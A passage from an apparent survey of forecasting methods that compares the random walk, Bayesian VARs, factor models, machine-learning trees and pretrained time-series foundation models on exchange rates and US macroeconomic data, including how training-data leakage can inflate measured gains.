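Meese and Rogoff's random walk with drift did much worse than the one without drift for the yen and the ten-currency average. Researchers who report beating "a random walk" should therefore state whether it included drift.

In *Exchange Rate Prediction Redux* (2018), Cheung, Chinn and colleagues retested old and new models and found that none consistently beat the random walk on mean squared error, although purchasing power parity did fairly well. Some models predicted the direction of change significantly better than chance. In most cases, the forecasts followed the actual exchange rates over time, but not one for one. The combinations of model and currency that worked in one period did not necessarily work in another.

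Engel and Wu (2024) are more positive in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, but about fit rather than forecasting. Their model explains the dollar's movements against the currencies of other rich economies (the G10) with real interest rates, expected inflation, the US trade balance, and measures of global risk and of the demand for liquid assets. The model's fit was poor from the 1970s to the early 1990s, but it has improved almost continuously since then and is now very good. Monetary and non-monetary variables matter about equally.

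They credit better monetary policy. If a central bank responds too weakly to inflation, a rise in expected inflation can be self-fulfilling, and the exchange rate can move for reasons unrelated to fundamentals. Inflation targeting removes that possibility. On this account, Meese and Rogoff tested their models in an unusually bad period.

Under Engel and West's theorem, a model can fit exchange rates well and still have almost no forecasting power. Engel and Wu measure success by R² and the significance of the coefficients, and their model explains the exchange rate partly by global risk in the same period. A forecaster would have to predict global risk first. Some of the improvement in fit may also reflect hindsight, since economists now know that the dollar tends to rise in financial crises, when investors want safe and liquid assets.

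More flexible statistical methods have not yet made the random walk easier to beat at short horizons. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) tests four methods that combine many decision trees (random forests, gradient boosting, XGBoost and AdaBoost) on the Canadian dollar's rate against the US dollar. None was more accurate than the random walk in a Diebold-Mariano test. That test can be biased against a larger model when the random walk is a special case of it, as it is for many exchange rate models. But the trees also relied mostly on the latest exchange rates and their recent averages, so they learned something close to the no-change forecast.

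## Models built on large datasets: Bayesian VARs, factor models and machine learning

A model that uses a hundred economic series has more information than one that uses only a variable's own past, but it also has more coefficients to estimate, and the errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy by more than the extra information improves it. Economists have dealt with this mostly by building simple forecasts into the large models or by condensing the data. On data from before 1985, such models beat simple benchmarks by wide margins. On data since then, the clearest gains have been for unemployment, mostly within two quarters, and even those disappeared after the pandemic.

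### The Minnesota prior

In the 1980s Robert Litterman, working with Thomas Doan and Christopher Sims, found a way to estimate a VAR without letting it fit noise. The method takes its name from Minnesota, where they developed it. Write the equation for variable i in a VAR as

yᵢ(t) = cᵢ + Σₖ Σⱼ Aₖ(i,j)·yⱼ(t−k) + error

where Aₖ(i,j) is the effect of variable j, k quarters ago, on variable i today. Before looking at the data, the forecaster states a belief about each coefficient, with a central value and a standard deviation:

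- Central value: δᵢ for the variable's own first lag, and 0 for every other coefficient.
- Standard deviation for the variable's own lags: λ/k.
- Standard deviation for other variables' lags: λ·θ·σᵢ/(k·σⱼ), with θ no greater than 1.

The starting point is the no-change forecast for a persistent variable such as an interest rate (δᵢ = 1), and the mean forecast for one that returns quickly to its average, such as GDP growth (δᵢ = 0). Dividing by k pulls the coefficients on older lags harder toward zero, and θ does the same to those on other variables' lags. The ratio σᵢ/σⱼ, where each σ is the typical size of surprises in that variable, only adjusts for units.

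The number λ sets how far the data can move the model from its starting point. With λ at zero the rich model is the naive one, and with a very large λ it is an ordinary VAR. In between, each estimate is a compromise. If b is the estimate from the data alone, s its standard error, m the central value and v the square of the prior's standard deviation, then, treating one coefficient in isolation,

estimate = m + w·(b − m), with w = v/(v + s²).

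With λ = 0.2, θ = 0.5, equal σ's and a standard error of 0.1, suppose the coefficient on a variable's own first lag is 0.90 from the data alone. Then w is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.92. If the coefficient on another variable's first lag is 0.30 from the data alone, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.15. The same 0.30 on another variable's fourth lag shrinks to 0.02.

### More variables need a tighter prior

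Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Large Bayesian VARs*, tested this idea on systems of 3, 7, 20 and 131 variables. With four lags, one equation has 13 coefficients in the smallest system and 525 in the largest, more than the number of quarters since the Second World War. They found that adding variables improved on small VARs' forecasts, provided the shrinkage was set in relation to the number of variables.

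A simplified example shows why λ has to fall as predictors are added. Suppose there are 160 quarters of data and a set of uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1, which together explain a fifth of the target's variance in equal shares. The more predictors there are, the smaller each true coefficient must be, and the prior works best when its standard deviation matches the typical size of the coefficients. The table gives the mean squared error that errors in the coefficients add to the forecast, as a share of the target's variance. Ignoring the predictors would add 0.20.

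| Number of predictors | Best prior standard deviation | Weight on the data | Added error, best prior | Added error, prior suited to ten predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

A forecaster who uses a hundred predictors with a prior suited to ten would do better to ignore the predictors. They still help if the prior is right, but much of their information is lost.

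Real macroeconomic series are easier to handle than this, because they move together. Bańbura and her co-authors point out that when many series carry similar information, a large dataset still yields the signal despite the heavier shrinkage. If the hundred predictors all measured the same thing, their small coefficients would add up to one large one, and the data would get 98 per cent of the weight in estimating their combined effect.

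The 131-variable system forecast clearly better than the two smallest ones, but the 20-variable system matched it, so most of the useful information seems to lie in about twenty series. Beating a small VAR is easier than beating a simple rule. Results also depend heavily on λ, and the Bayesian VAR that did so badly against the DSGE model used a default value.

### Factor forecasts

James Stock and Mark Watson took a different route in 2002. Instead of restraining a large number of coefficients, they condensed the data first. The steps are:

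1. Convert each series to a growth rate or a change where needed, so that it has no trend, and rescale it to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Assume that each series is a mixture of a few common factors plus its own noise: xᵢ(t) = lᵢ₁F₁(t) + … + lᵢᵣFᵣ(t) + eᵢ(t).
3. Estimate the factors by principal components. The first component is the weighted average of all the series that varies the most, for weights whose squares sum to 1. The next is the most variable average that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.
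4. Regress the target h periods ahead on its own recent values and the factors: y(t+h) = c + a₁y(t) + … + aₚy(t−p+1) + b₁F₁(t) + … + bᵣFᵣ(t) + error.
5. Put in the latest values to get the forecast.

With three factors and four lags, the final forecasting equation has eight coefficients, whether the dataset has 20 series or 200. Averaging the series also reduces noise. If the common factor and independent noise each accounted for half the variance of every series, the factor would account for 99 per cent of the variance of an average of 100 series.

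The weakness is in step 3, which picks the averages that best describe the predictors, whether or not they help to forecast the target. Shrinkage fits the target directly. In practice the two approaches often give similar forecasts. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients toward zero, gives nearly the same forecasts as a factor model when the predictors are many and strongly correlated. A large Bayesian VAR is close to a set of ridge regressions. Both approaches are still standard benchmarks for newer methods, including in the 2026 real-time test covered in the next section.

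### The gains before and after 1985

D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2009), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, measured how much large datasets helped in different periods. They used 131 monthly US series from 1959 to 2003, estimated every equation on the latest ten years of data, and forecast 1 to 12 months ahead. Their factor model adds common factors to an autoregression.

Their naive forecast differs by variable. For industrial production and employment, it is a mean forecast, the average growth over the past ten years. For unemployment and interest rates, it is the latest value plus the average past change. For inflation, it is the latest twelve-month rate plus the average past change, so at twelve months it is nearly the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast. The table gives RMSEs relative to this naive forecast, calculated as the square roots of the ratios that D'Agostino and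 his co-authors report.

| Variable | Months ahead | Autoregression, 1971–84 | Factor model, 1971–84 | Autoregression, 1985–2002 | Factor model, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI inflation | 3 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| CPI inflation | 12 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Industrial production | 3 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
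| Unemployment | 3 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Unemployment | 12 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Payroll employment | 3 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Payroll employment | 12 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 3 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 12 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Before 1985 the factor model cut the naive forecast's error a year ahead by a quarter to a third for every variable except the interest rate, far more than the autoregression did. After 1985 it was less accurate than the naive forecast for inflation and industrial production a year ahead, and none of its twelve-month gains was statistically significant. Payroll employment stayed predictable, but a plain autoregression predicted it at least as well from three months on, so the other 130 series added nothing at those horizons. The factors kept helping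 only for unemployment, where they reduced the autoregression's error by 6 or 7 per cent three and six months ahead and by less than 2 per cent at twelve.

The factor model's inflation forecasts became more accurate in absolute terms. Their twelve-month RMSE fell from about 2.0 percentage points to 1.4, but the naive forecast's fell from 3.1 to 1.25. Studies that pooled the two periods missed this reversal. Over 1970 to 2003, the factor model's error for CPI inflation a year ahead was 23 per cent smaller than the naive forecast's, which would have seemed to favour the factor model strongly even though it had been less accurate than the naive forecast since 1985.

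Forecasts based on human judgement also became less accurate relative to the naive forecast. In the same study, the Greenbook's RMSE for the change in inflation over four quarters, counting the current quarter as the first, was 0.48 times the naive forecast's in 1975 to 1984 and 1.09 times in 1985 to 1999. The ratios for the Survey of Professional Forecasters were 0.57 and 1.35. For output growth over four quarters, the survey's ratio rose from 0.68 to 0.86, and its advantage over the naive forecast in the later period was not statistically significant.

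### Smaller shocks or different relationships

A large model could lose its advantage because the shocks became smaller or because the links between variables changed. D'Agostino and his co-authors tried to separate the two explanations with a simulation. For each period, they estimated a VAR of three factors and the target variable. They then generated artificial data from one period's coefficients and the other's shock variances, and measured the VAR's relative RMSE again.

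For CPI inflation, the ratio was 0.65 with both coefficients and shocks from the early period and 1.01 with both from the later one. It was 0.70 with early coefficients and later shocks, and 0.95 with later coefficients and early shocks. The change in coefficients therefore accounts for most of the loss. The pattern was similar for most of the other variables, but not for unemployment, where this VAR did not beat the naive forecast in either period.

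This conflicts less than it seems to with Stock and Watson's account, in which inflation became harder to forecast because the shocks to its trend shrank. When these shocks shrink relative to the noise, the best weights on past inflation change, and this shows up as a change in a VAR's coefficients.

An earlier version of the study, by D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006), identified some of the predictive relationships that broke down. Before 1985, measures of real activity were the best predictors of inflation, but afterwards no series in the panel improved on the naive forecast. For output, much of the decline in predictability occurred because the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates lost much of its connection with the business cycle. Some of that connection may have survived, since the same kind of gap still slightly improved Kotchoni and Stevanovic's recession-risk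 forecasts.

### Machine learning and curved relationships

Factor models and Bayesian VARs are linear, so a given change in a predictor always has the same effect. Machine learning methods can also capture effects that change with circumstances, such as a credit squeeze that matters only when banks are already weak. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) cites a study of inflation by Medeiros and colleagues (2021) and a broader study he co-wrote (2022) as evidence that these methods can improve forecasts of key variables when applied carefully to large sets of predictors. He also describes a familiar disappointment, in which a random forest trained on a large panel forecasts much worse than an autoregression with four lags.

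Chi and colleagues tested directly whether nonlinear relationships improve forecasts. They forecast the monthly change in US unemployment from 130 series, using a neural network that could become a linear model if that fit the data better. They chose the shrinkage strength that forecast best over 1980 to 1999 and tested that choice on 2000 to 2024. The benchmark was a constant forecast taken from the past distribution of changes. They forecast both the median and the 95th percentile, a bad case that the actual change should exceed in only one month in twenty. The table shows the change in average loss relative to the constant forecast. For the median, this loss is proportional to the mean absolute error.

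| Forecast, one month ahead | Neural network | Linear version |
|---|---|---|
| Median | −5% | −7% |
| 95th percentile | −17% | −28% |
| Median, with no shrinkage | +50% | +13% |

The network's flexibility brought no gain, and without shrinkage it made the forecasts much worse. Chi and colleagues report that the linear and nonlinear forecasts were also nearly identical one year ahead. The large dataset was more useful for warning of sharp rises in unemployment than for improving the central forecast, where the gains were within about one and a half standard errors of zero. Because Chi and colleagues used revised data and a constant benchmark, a forecaster at the time would probably have gained less, particularly over an autoregression.

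### Why trees lose to autoregressions

Decision trees sort past quarters into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether unemployment rose by more than 0.2 points last quarter, and forecast the average outcome of the group that matches current conditions. They are an inefficient way to fit a straight line, which a regression describes with two coefficients. If the predictor's values are evenly spread, two groups miss a quarter of the variance that the line explains and four groups miss a sixteenth, and the tree has to estimate each group's average from a fraction of the data. This is a disadvantage in quarterly forecasting, where most of what is predictable is close to linear and a typical training sample has about 250 quarters.

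Goulet Coulombe's LGB+ method is a response to this. It extends LightGBM, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees, and works in these steps:

1. Start by forecasting the target's average for every past quarter, and calculate the errors.
2. On a random subset of the quarters, fit a small tree to the errors. Separately, fit a straight line using the single predictor most correlated with them, out of a random selection of predictors.
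3. Compare the tree and the line on the quarters left out of the subset, and keep whichever does better.
4. Add a small fraction of it to the forecast, recalculate the errors, and repeat many times.

An alternating version skips the comparison and adds one line after each block of trees.

### The 2026 road test

Goulet Coulombe forecast six US variables one, two and four quarters ahead, with a separate equation for each horizon. The predictors were series from FRED-QD (the quarterly counterpart of FRED-MD), lags, moving averages and four common factors. He lagged 37 slow series by a quarter to allow for publication delays, but does not appear to have used data vintages. The table gives RMSEs relative to an AR(4) benchmark for 2007 to 2019, which includes the Great Recession. The factor model has four lags of the target and two of each factor. There is no factor model figure for the interest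 rate gap (ten-year minus three-month Treasury yields), which the survey does not cover.

| Variable | Quarters ahead | Factor model | Random forest | Boosted trees | LGB+ | Survey of Professional Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.07 |
| Unemployment | 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Unemployment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
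| GDP growth | 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GDP growth | 2 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| GDP growth | 4 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.21 |
| Industrial production | 2 | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Industrial production | 4 | 1.22 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Housing starts | 1 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
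| Housing starts | 2 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Housing starts | 4 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| CPI inflation | 1 | 1.19 | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| CPI inflation | 2 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CPI inflation | 4 | 1.46 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Interest rate gap, change | 1 | – | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.06 | – |
| Interest rate gap, change | 2 | – | 0.93 | 1.16 | 1.05 | – |
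| Interest rate gap, change | 4 | – | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.21 | – |

LGB+ cut the error for unemployment by 33 per cent one quarter ahead and 29 per cent two quarters ahead, much more than the trees alone. Most of the one-quarter gain came from the model's linear terms, which used recent unemployment, a survey of banks' willingness to lend, and new claims for unemployment benefit. Claims lead unemployment because people usually file them when they lose their jobs. Two quarters ahead, financial variables such as bank lending and the premium on commercial paper contributed most. The 33 per cent gain is just short of significance at the 5 per cent level in a Diebold-Mariano test (a statistic of 1.86), probably because much of it comes from a single recession.

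The alternating version did about as well for unemployment one quarter ahead (0.68), but its ratio was 0.99 at four quarters. For industrial production one quarter ahead, it did better than the other version, with a ratio of 0.88 against 1.01. A forecaster in 2007 could not have known which version to use for each variable.

### What is left at four quarters

Four quarters ahead, LGB+ still beat the AR(4) for unemployment and inflation but did worse for the other four variables. Its 13 per cent gain for unemployment was about the same as those of plain boosted trees, the random forest and the survey, so the gain was not specific to LGB+. A model pretrained on synthetic data, a type covered in the next section, reduced the ratio to 0.72.

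Despite its large dataset and sophisticated method, LGB+ may have forecast inflation no better than last year's inflation rate would have. It beat an autoregression by 9 per cent at this horizon in 2007 to 2019, while the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast of CPI inflation, which uses only last year's rate, did so by about 12 per cent after 1984. The periods differ, and the exact targets may too.

Beyond two quarters, a large dataset adds little to forecasts of GDP growth, industrial production and housing starts, as the D'Agostino study found for industrial production after 1985. The ordinary factor model was less accurate than the autoregression for all three. Among the methods in the table, the survey had the most accurate four-quarter forecasts of GDP growth, and its 7 per cent gain is statistically significant.

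### After the pandemic

Goulet Coulombe repeated the test on post-pandemic data, starting in 2022 for unemployment, GDP growth and industrial production, and in 2021 for the other variables. Both samples end in early 2025. This table compares the four-quarter results in the two periods. Kernel ridge regression shrinks its estimates heavily and relies on past quarters resembling the present one.

| Variable | LGB+, before | LGB+, after | Random forest, before | Random forest, after | Kernel ridge, before | Kernel ridge, after | Survey, before | Survey, after |
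|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.87 | 1.56 | 0.90 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| GDP growth | 1.04 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Industrial production | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| Housing starts | 1.05 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| CPI inflation | 0.91 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
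| Interest rate gap, change | 1.21 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 0.95 | 1.02 | – | – |

The two variables whose four-quarter forecasts LGB+ had improved were now among those whose forecasts it made worse. One quarter ahead, its ratio for unemployment rose from 0.67 to 1.39, and the factor model's rose from 0.89 to 1.94.

Goulet Coulombe attributes the failures to signs of a recession that never came. Before 2022, high interest rates, cautious banks and falling production of nondurable materials had usually preceded a downturn. All of these signs appeared after the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply in 2022, and the models forecast a jump in unemployment. To find which predictors made the forecasts worse, he shuffled each one's values at random and measured how the error changed. If shuffling a predictor reduces the error, the model would have done better without it. Shuffling materials production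 reduced the error for industrial production. Shuffling building permits, the best predictor of housing starts before the pandemic, reduced the error for housing starts one quarter ahead.

Housing was a partial exception because it did slow, as past rate rises would suggest. The alternating version of LGB+ had a relative RMSE of 0.83 one quarter ahead. Its forecast for the third quarter of 2022 put the most weight on the year just before and on 1981, when mortgage rates were near 18 per cent. It put almost no weight on the housing crash of 2007 and 2008, which had a different cause.

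Every machine learning method beat the AR(4) by 12 per cent or more at forecasting GDP growth four quarters ahead, mostly because the AR(4) made a few very large errors. Measured by average absolute error, which gives large errors less weight, the gain of LGB+ shrinks from 39 to 20 per cent, and that of the random forest from 35 to 6. The thirteen quarters contain only three non-overlapping four-quarter periods, so none of these rankings is secure.

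According to Goulet Coulombe, professional forecasters did not predict a recession, and their error for unemployment four quarters ahead was half the autoregression's. But they were no more reliable than the models on inflation, where their error one quarter ahead was 59 per cent larger than the autoregression's.

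## Pretrained time-series models

The models in earlier sections learn from the series they forecast and from other economic data of the same period. A time-series foundation model learns first from a huge collection of other series, and can then forecast, say, US employment without any new estimation. In the most careful real-time test so far, the best of these models beat a first-order autoregression for most US monthly series, but the typical gain a year ahead was half a per cent. Some studies report larger gains, mostly for models whose training data could have included the outcomes being forecast.

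### How the models learn and forecast

The forecast is a fixed function of a series' own history:

f(t,h) = g(y(1), …, y(t); h, θ)

The numbers in θ, from about a million to several hundred million of them, are the same for every series. Developers choose them in a long sequence of small steps:

1. Take a series from the training collection and rescale it, so that its units do not matter.
2. Cut it at a random date and hide everything after the cut.
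3. Forecast the hidden values from the visible ones and measure the loss.
4. Change θ slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeat with another series.

The loss usually covers several quantiles. For quantile τ, it is τ·(y − f) when the outcome y is above the forecast f, and (1 − τ)·(f − y) when it is below. With τ = 0.5 this is half the absolute error, so the central forecast is a median. With τ = 0.9, the loss is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high by the same amount, so the best forecast is a level that the outcome exceeds about one time in ten.

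To forecast a new series, the user supplies its history and the model computes the forecast with θ unchanged, which developers call zero-shot forecasting. One fixed function can suit a series that played no part in choosing it, much as least squares uses a fixed formula to turn any history into a coefficient and a forecast. Training finds such a formula by trial and error.

The formula also depends on the training collection. Suppose every training series follows an AR(1), with coefficients that average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. For a new series, least squares estimates a coefficient of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.1. The formula that does best across the collection will treat the coefficient as about 0.82. A Bayesian VAR combines its prior with the data in the same way, and here the training collection is in effect the prior.

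That prior may be a poor fit for economic data. In *Introducing BISTRO*, Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report that Salesforce's Moirai model was trained on 27 billion observations, only about 0.1 per cent of them economic or financial. When they applied it to macroeconomic series, it performed poorly and made little use of the other variables they supplied.

Most of these models are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer divides the history into short stretches and calculates how much weight to give each in the forecast. In a VAR the weights on past quarters are fixed once estimated, but a transformer recalculates them for every new history, so it can draw on an earlier period that resembles the present. Amazon's Chronos-2, which has 120 million parameters, also calculates weights across related series, so it can forecast several together. Ansari, Shchur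 and colleagues (2026, *Chronos-2*) taught it to do this by training it on artificial groups of series that they had linked in random ways, some with time lags.

### Two leaks

An economist can test an autoregression on past years by estimating it only on earlier data. The developers of a foundation model have already fitted its parameters to their training data, which may include the test years.

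The first leak occurs when the training data include the outcomes being forecast. If a model released in 2025 forecasts 2008 from data up to 2007, its parameters may already reflect the financial crisis. This can happen even if the model isn't given dates, because decades of monthly figures are distinctive enough to identify the series. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) tested six foundation models. Three of them (Lag-Llama, Moirai and IBM's TTM) had been trained on an archive containing a large part of FRED-MD, the dataset used in the test.

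The second leak comes from data revisions. On average, agencies revise their first estimate of annualized GDP growth by more than one percentage point. A model trained on the final figures has learned relationships that a forecaster at the time could not have seen as clearly. This can happen even if the training data end before the test period begins.

Even small leaks can matter here. Fitting ten useless predictors to 400 months of data lowers the mean squared error in those months by about 2.5 per cent on average, and the RMSE by 1.3 per cent. Most of the gains reported for foundation models a year ahead are smaller than that.

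Carriero and colleagues could not remove the leaks from other developers' models, so they gave the econometric models similar hindsight. They estimated a Bayesian VAR and a factor model on data up to December 2022, then used them to "forecast" 1985 to 2019. Without hindsight, these models had been about as accurate as the better foundation models, but with it they beat an AR(1) for most series at every horizon and were clearly more accurate than Moirai and Google's TimesFM. The comparison shows that hindsight can matter more than the choice of model, though it probably exaggerates the effect on foundation models, because the VAR had only about 120 series to fit, while Moirai's parameters had to fit billions of unrelated observations.

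### A model trained only on what was known

In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) later built a model that avoids both leaks. They trained the model, which has about one million parameters, in two stages.

The first stage of training used only artificial series, about ten million in all. Some had trends and seasonal cycles, and others had sudden steps, spikes, or a tendency to return to an average. This stage took about a day on one graphics processor.

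The second stage adapts the model to the US economy, and they repeated it for every monthly vintage of FRED-MD:

1. Take the dataset exactly as it stood in that month.
2. Estimate a factor model, two kinds of Bayesian VAR and a set of simple autoregressions on it.
3. Simulate artificial economies from these models, each with 126 series over 400 months. Make others by joining random blocks of the real data from that vintage.
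4. Continue training on 2,100 of these artificial economies, which takes about nine minutes.

The model therefore never learns from a figure that was unavailable on the forecast date. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that a little hindsight remains. For example, they took the transformation for each series from a 2016 article that had used the full revised data.

In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib and Tan (2025) estimated a DSGE model on an early part of the data, simulated millions of artificial datasets from it, and trained a transformer on these together with real data.

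### The real-time results

The MACROCAST test covers 123 monthly US series and forecasts made from August 1999 to December 2024. Carriero and colleagues used real-time data and scored the forecasts against the figures available about six months after the target month. They left out targets from January to June 2020. Horizon 0 is the current month (a nowcast), and horizon 1 is the next month. The benchmark is an AR(1), and the table gives the median relative RMSE across all series.

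| Months ahead | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.007 | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.984 | 0.959 |
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.971 |
| 3 | 1.017 | 1.004 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| 6 | 1.013 | 1.005 | 0.992 | 1.002 | 0.992 |
| 12 | 1.029 | 1.007 | 0.996 | 1.003 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST did slightly better than Chronos-2 at most horizons, even though Chronos-2 may have been trained on data from the period it was forecasting. The two econometric models were less accurate than the AR(1) at horizons of three months or more.

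MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for about 80 per cent of combinations of series and horizon. The share was 86 per cent one month ahead and still about 75 per cent at twelve months, where the median reduction in RMSE was only half a per cent. A model can win this often with such a small median gain if its relative RMSEs are tightly clustered just below 1. For example, if they followed a normal distribution centred on 0.995 at twelve months, a standard deviation of 0.007 would put about three-quarters of them below 1. The actual distribution was similarly narrow, and MACROCAST was rarely much worse than the AR(1) for any series.

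A gain of half a per cent is easy to produce without predicting any of a series' ups and downs. A year ahead, the AR(1) forecast and any sensible rival are close to the historical average for most series. If the AR(1)'s estimate of that average is wrong by a tenth of the series' standard deviation, its mean squared error is 1 per cent too high and its RMSE half a per cent. A model with a slightly better estimate of the average could therefore beat the AR(1) for most series.

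The wins are also not independent, because the dataset includes related series such as total employment, employment in goods production and employment in durable goods manufacturing. A model that forecasts one of these well will usually forecast the others well too. More than half of MACROCAST's gains for individual series were statistically significant at the 10 per cent level only for the current month and the next.

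### Where the gains are

Averages over 123 series hide a few variables with larger gains. The next table shows relative RMSEs for four important ones.

| Variable | Months ahead | Bayesian VAR | Factor model | Chronos-2 | Moirai 2.0 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | 1 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Payroll employment | 12 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
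| Unemployment rate | 1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Unemployment rate | 12 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Industrial production | 1 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Federal funds rate | 1 | 1.56 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Federal funds rate | 12 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.99 |

The targets are growth rates for employment and production, and monthly changes for the other two variables. MACROCAST's gain for employment was large and statistically significant even a year ahead. For unemployment, the Bayesian VAR and Chronos-2 did much better than MACROCAST one month ahead, but no model had a useful advantage at twelve months.

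Housing starts and permits were the other exception, and the gains for these series grew with the horizon. At twelve months their median relative RMSE was 0.76 for Chronos-2, 0.79 for Moirai 2.0 and 0.92 for MACROCAST. The two models with the largest gains are also the two whose training data may have included the outcomes. Knowing about the period's one great housing collapse, from 2007 to 2009, would have helped a great deal. Carriero and colleagues note that the larger models' advantage could partly reflect their broader training data.

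Part of the gain for employment and housing may come from a weak benchmark, because an iterated AR(1) forecasts poorly when a series mixes a persistent component with short-lived noise. If each accounts for half of a monthly series' variance and the persistent component has a coefficient of 0.95, the best forecast from the series' own past has an RMSE 10 per cent lower than the AR(1)'s at MACROCAST's one-month horizon and 5 per cent lower at twelve months. An autoregression with more lags would achieve much of this improvement.

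The econometric models may also have been weaker than necessary. The Bayesian VAR's RMSE for the current month's federal funds rate was 1.65 times the AR(1)'s. Carriero and colleagues attribute this to the data transformations, which turn the slow-moving rate into monthly changes. They also appear to have kept the extreme months of early 2020 in the data used to estimate later forecasts, although they excluded those months from the scoring.

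The evaluation also lacks a comparison with a simple average of the econometric models' forecasts. MACROCAST learns from economies simulated with all of these models, so it may be roughly averaging them. Averages of several forecasts are often more accurate than the individual forecasts.

The test is almost uninformative for prices a year ahead because of its target. FRED-MD's standard transformation turns a price index into the change in monthly inflation, so the twelve-month forecast predicts how inflation will change in one particular month a year from now. MACROCAST's median relative RMSE for the price group was 0.999. This does not measure accuracy in predicting average inflation over the next year, which is what the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast predicts, and the study does not include that forecast as a benchmark.

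MACROCAST's advantage also varied over time, and was largest around the 2001 recession and the 2008–2009 financial crisis. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019. MACROCAST did worse than the AR(1) on the federal funds rate when the Fed raised it in 2022 and 2023, and on unemployment from 2022 to 2024, when Goulet Coulombe's machine learning models also failed.

### The earlier test on revised data

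Carriero and colleagues compared more models in their first study (2024, since updated) but did not rule out either leak. They forecast 120 FRED-MD series for 1985 to 2019, again with an AR(1) as the benchmark. Their first horizon is the first month without data, so it corresponds to horizon 0 in the MACROCAST test. The table gives the median relative RMSE and the worst result for any series.

| Model | 1 month, median | 1 month, worst | 12 months, median | 12 months, worst |
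|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 1.16 | 0.999 | 1.16 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 1.10 | 0.999 | 1.13 |
| Chronos | 0.961 | 1.09 | 0.993 | 1.08 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 1.10 | 0.979 | 1.10 |
| Moirai 1.0, large | 0.999 | 1.44 | 1.001 | 1.32 |
| Moirai 2.0, small | 0.968 | 1.07 | 0.995 | 1.19 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 1.48 | 1.001 | 1.44 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.015 | 7.27 | 1.009 | 2.43 |
| TTM | 1.044 | 2.96 | 1.002 | 2.26 |
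| TimeGPT | 1.077 | 1.53 | 1.063 | 1.52 |

Several of the first foundation models made forecasts that economists would have rejected. Newer versions did better in both typical and worst cases, except that Chronos-2's worst cases were about the same as its predecessor's.

Chronos-2's median gain at twelve months was 2.1 per cent in this study and 0.4 per cent in the real-time one. For the first month without data the gains were similar, at 5.5 and 4.8 per cent. Revised data may have inflated this study's long-horizon gain, but the two studies also cover different periods, so the comparison can't show whether it did.

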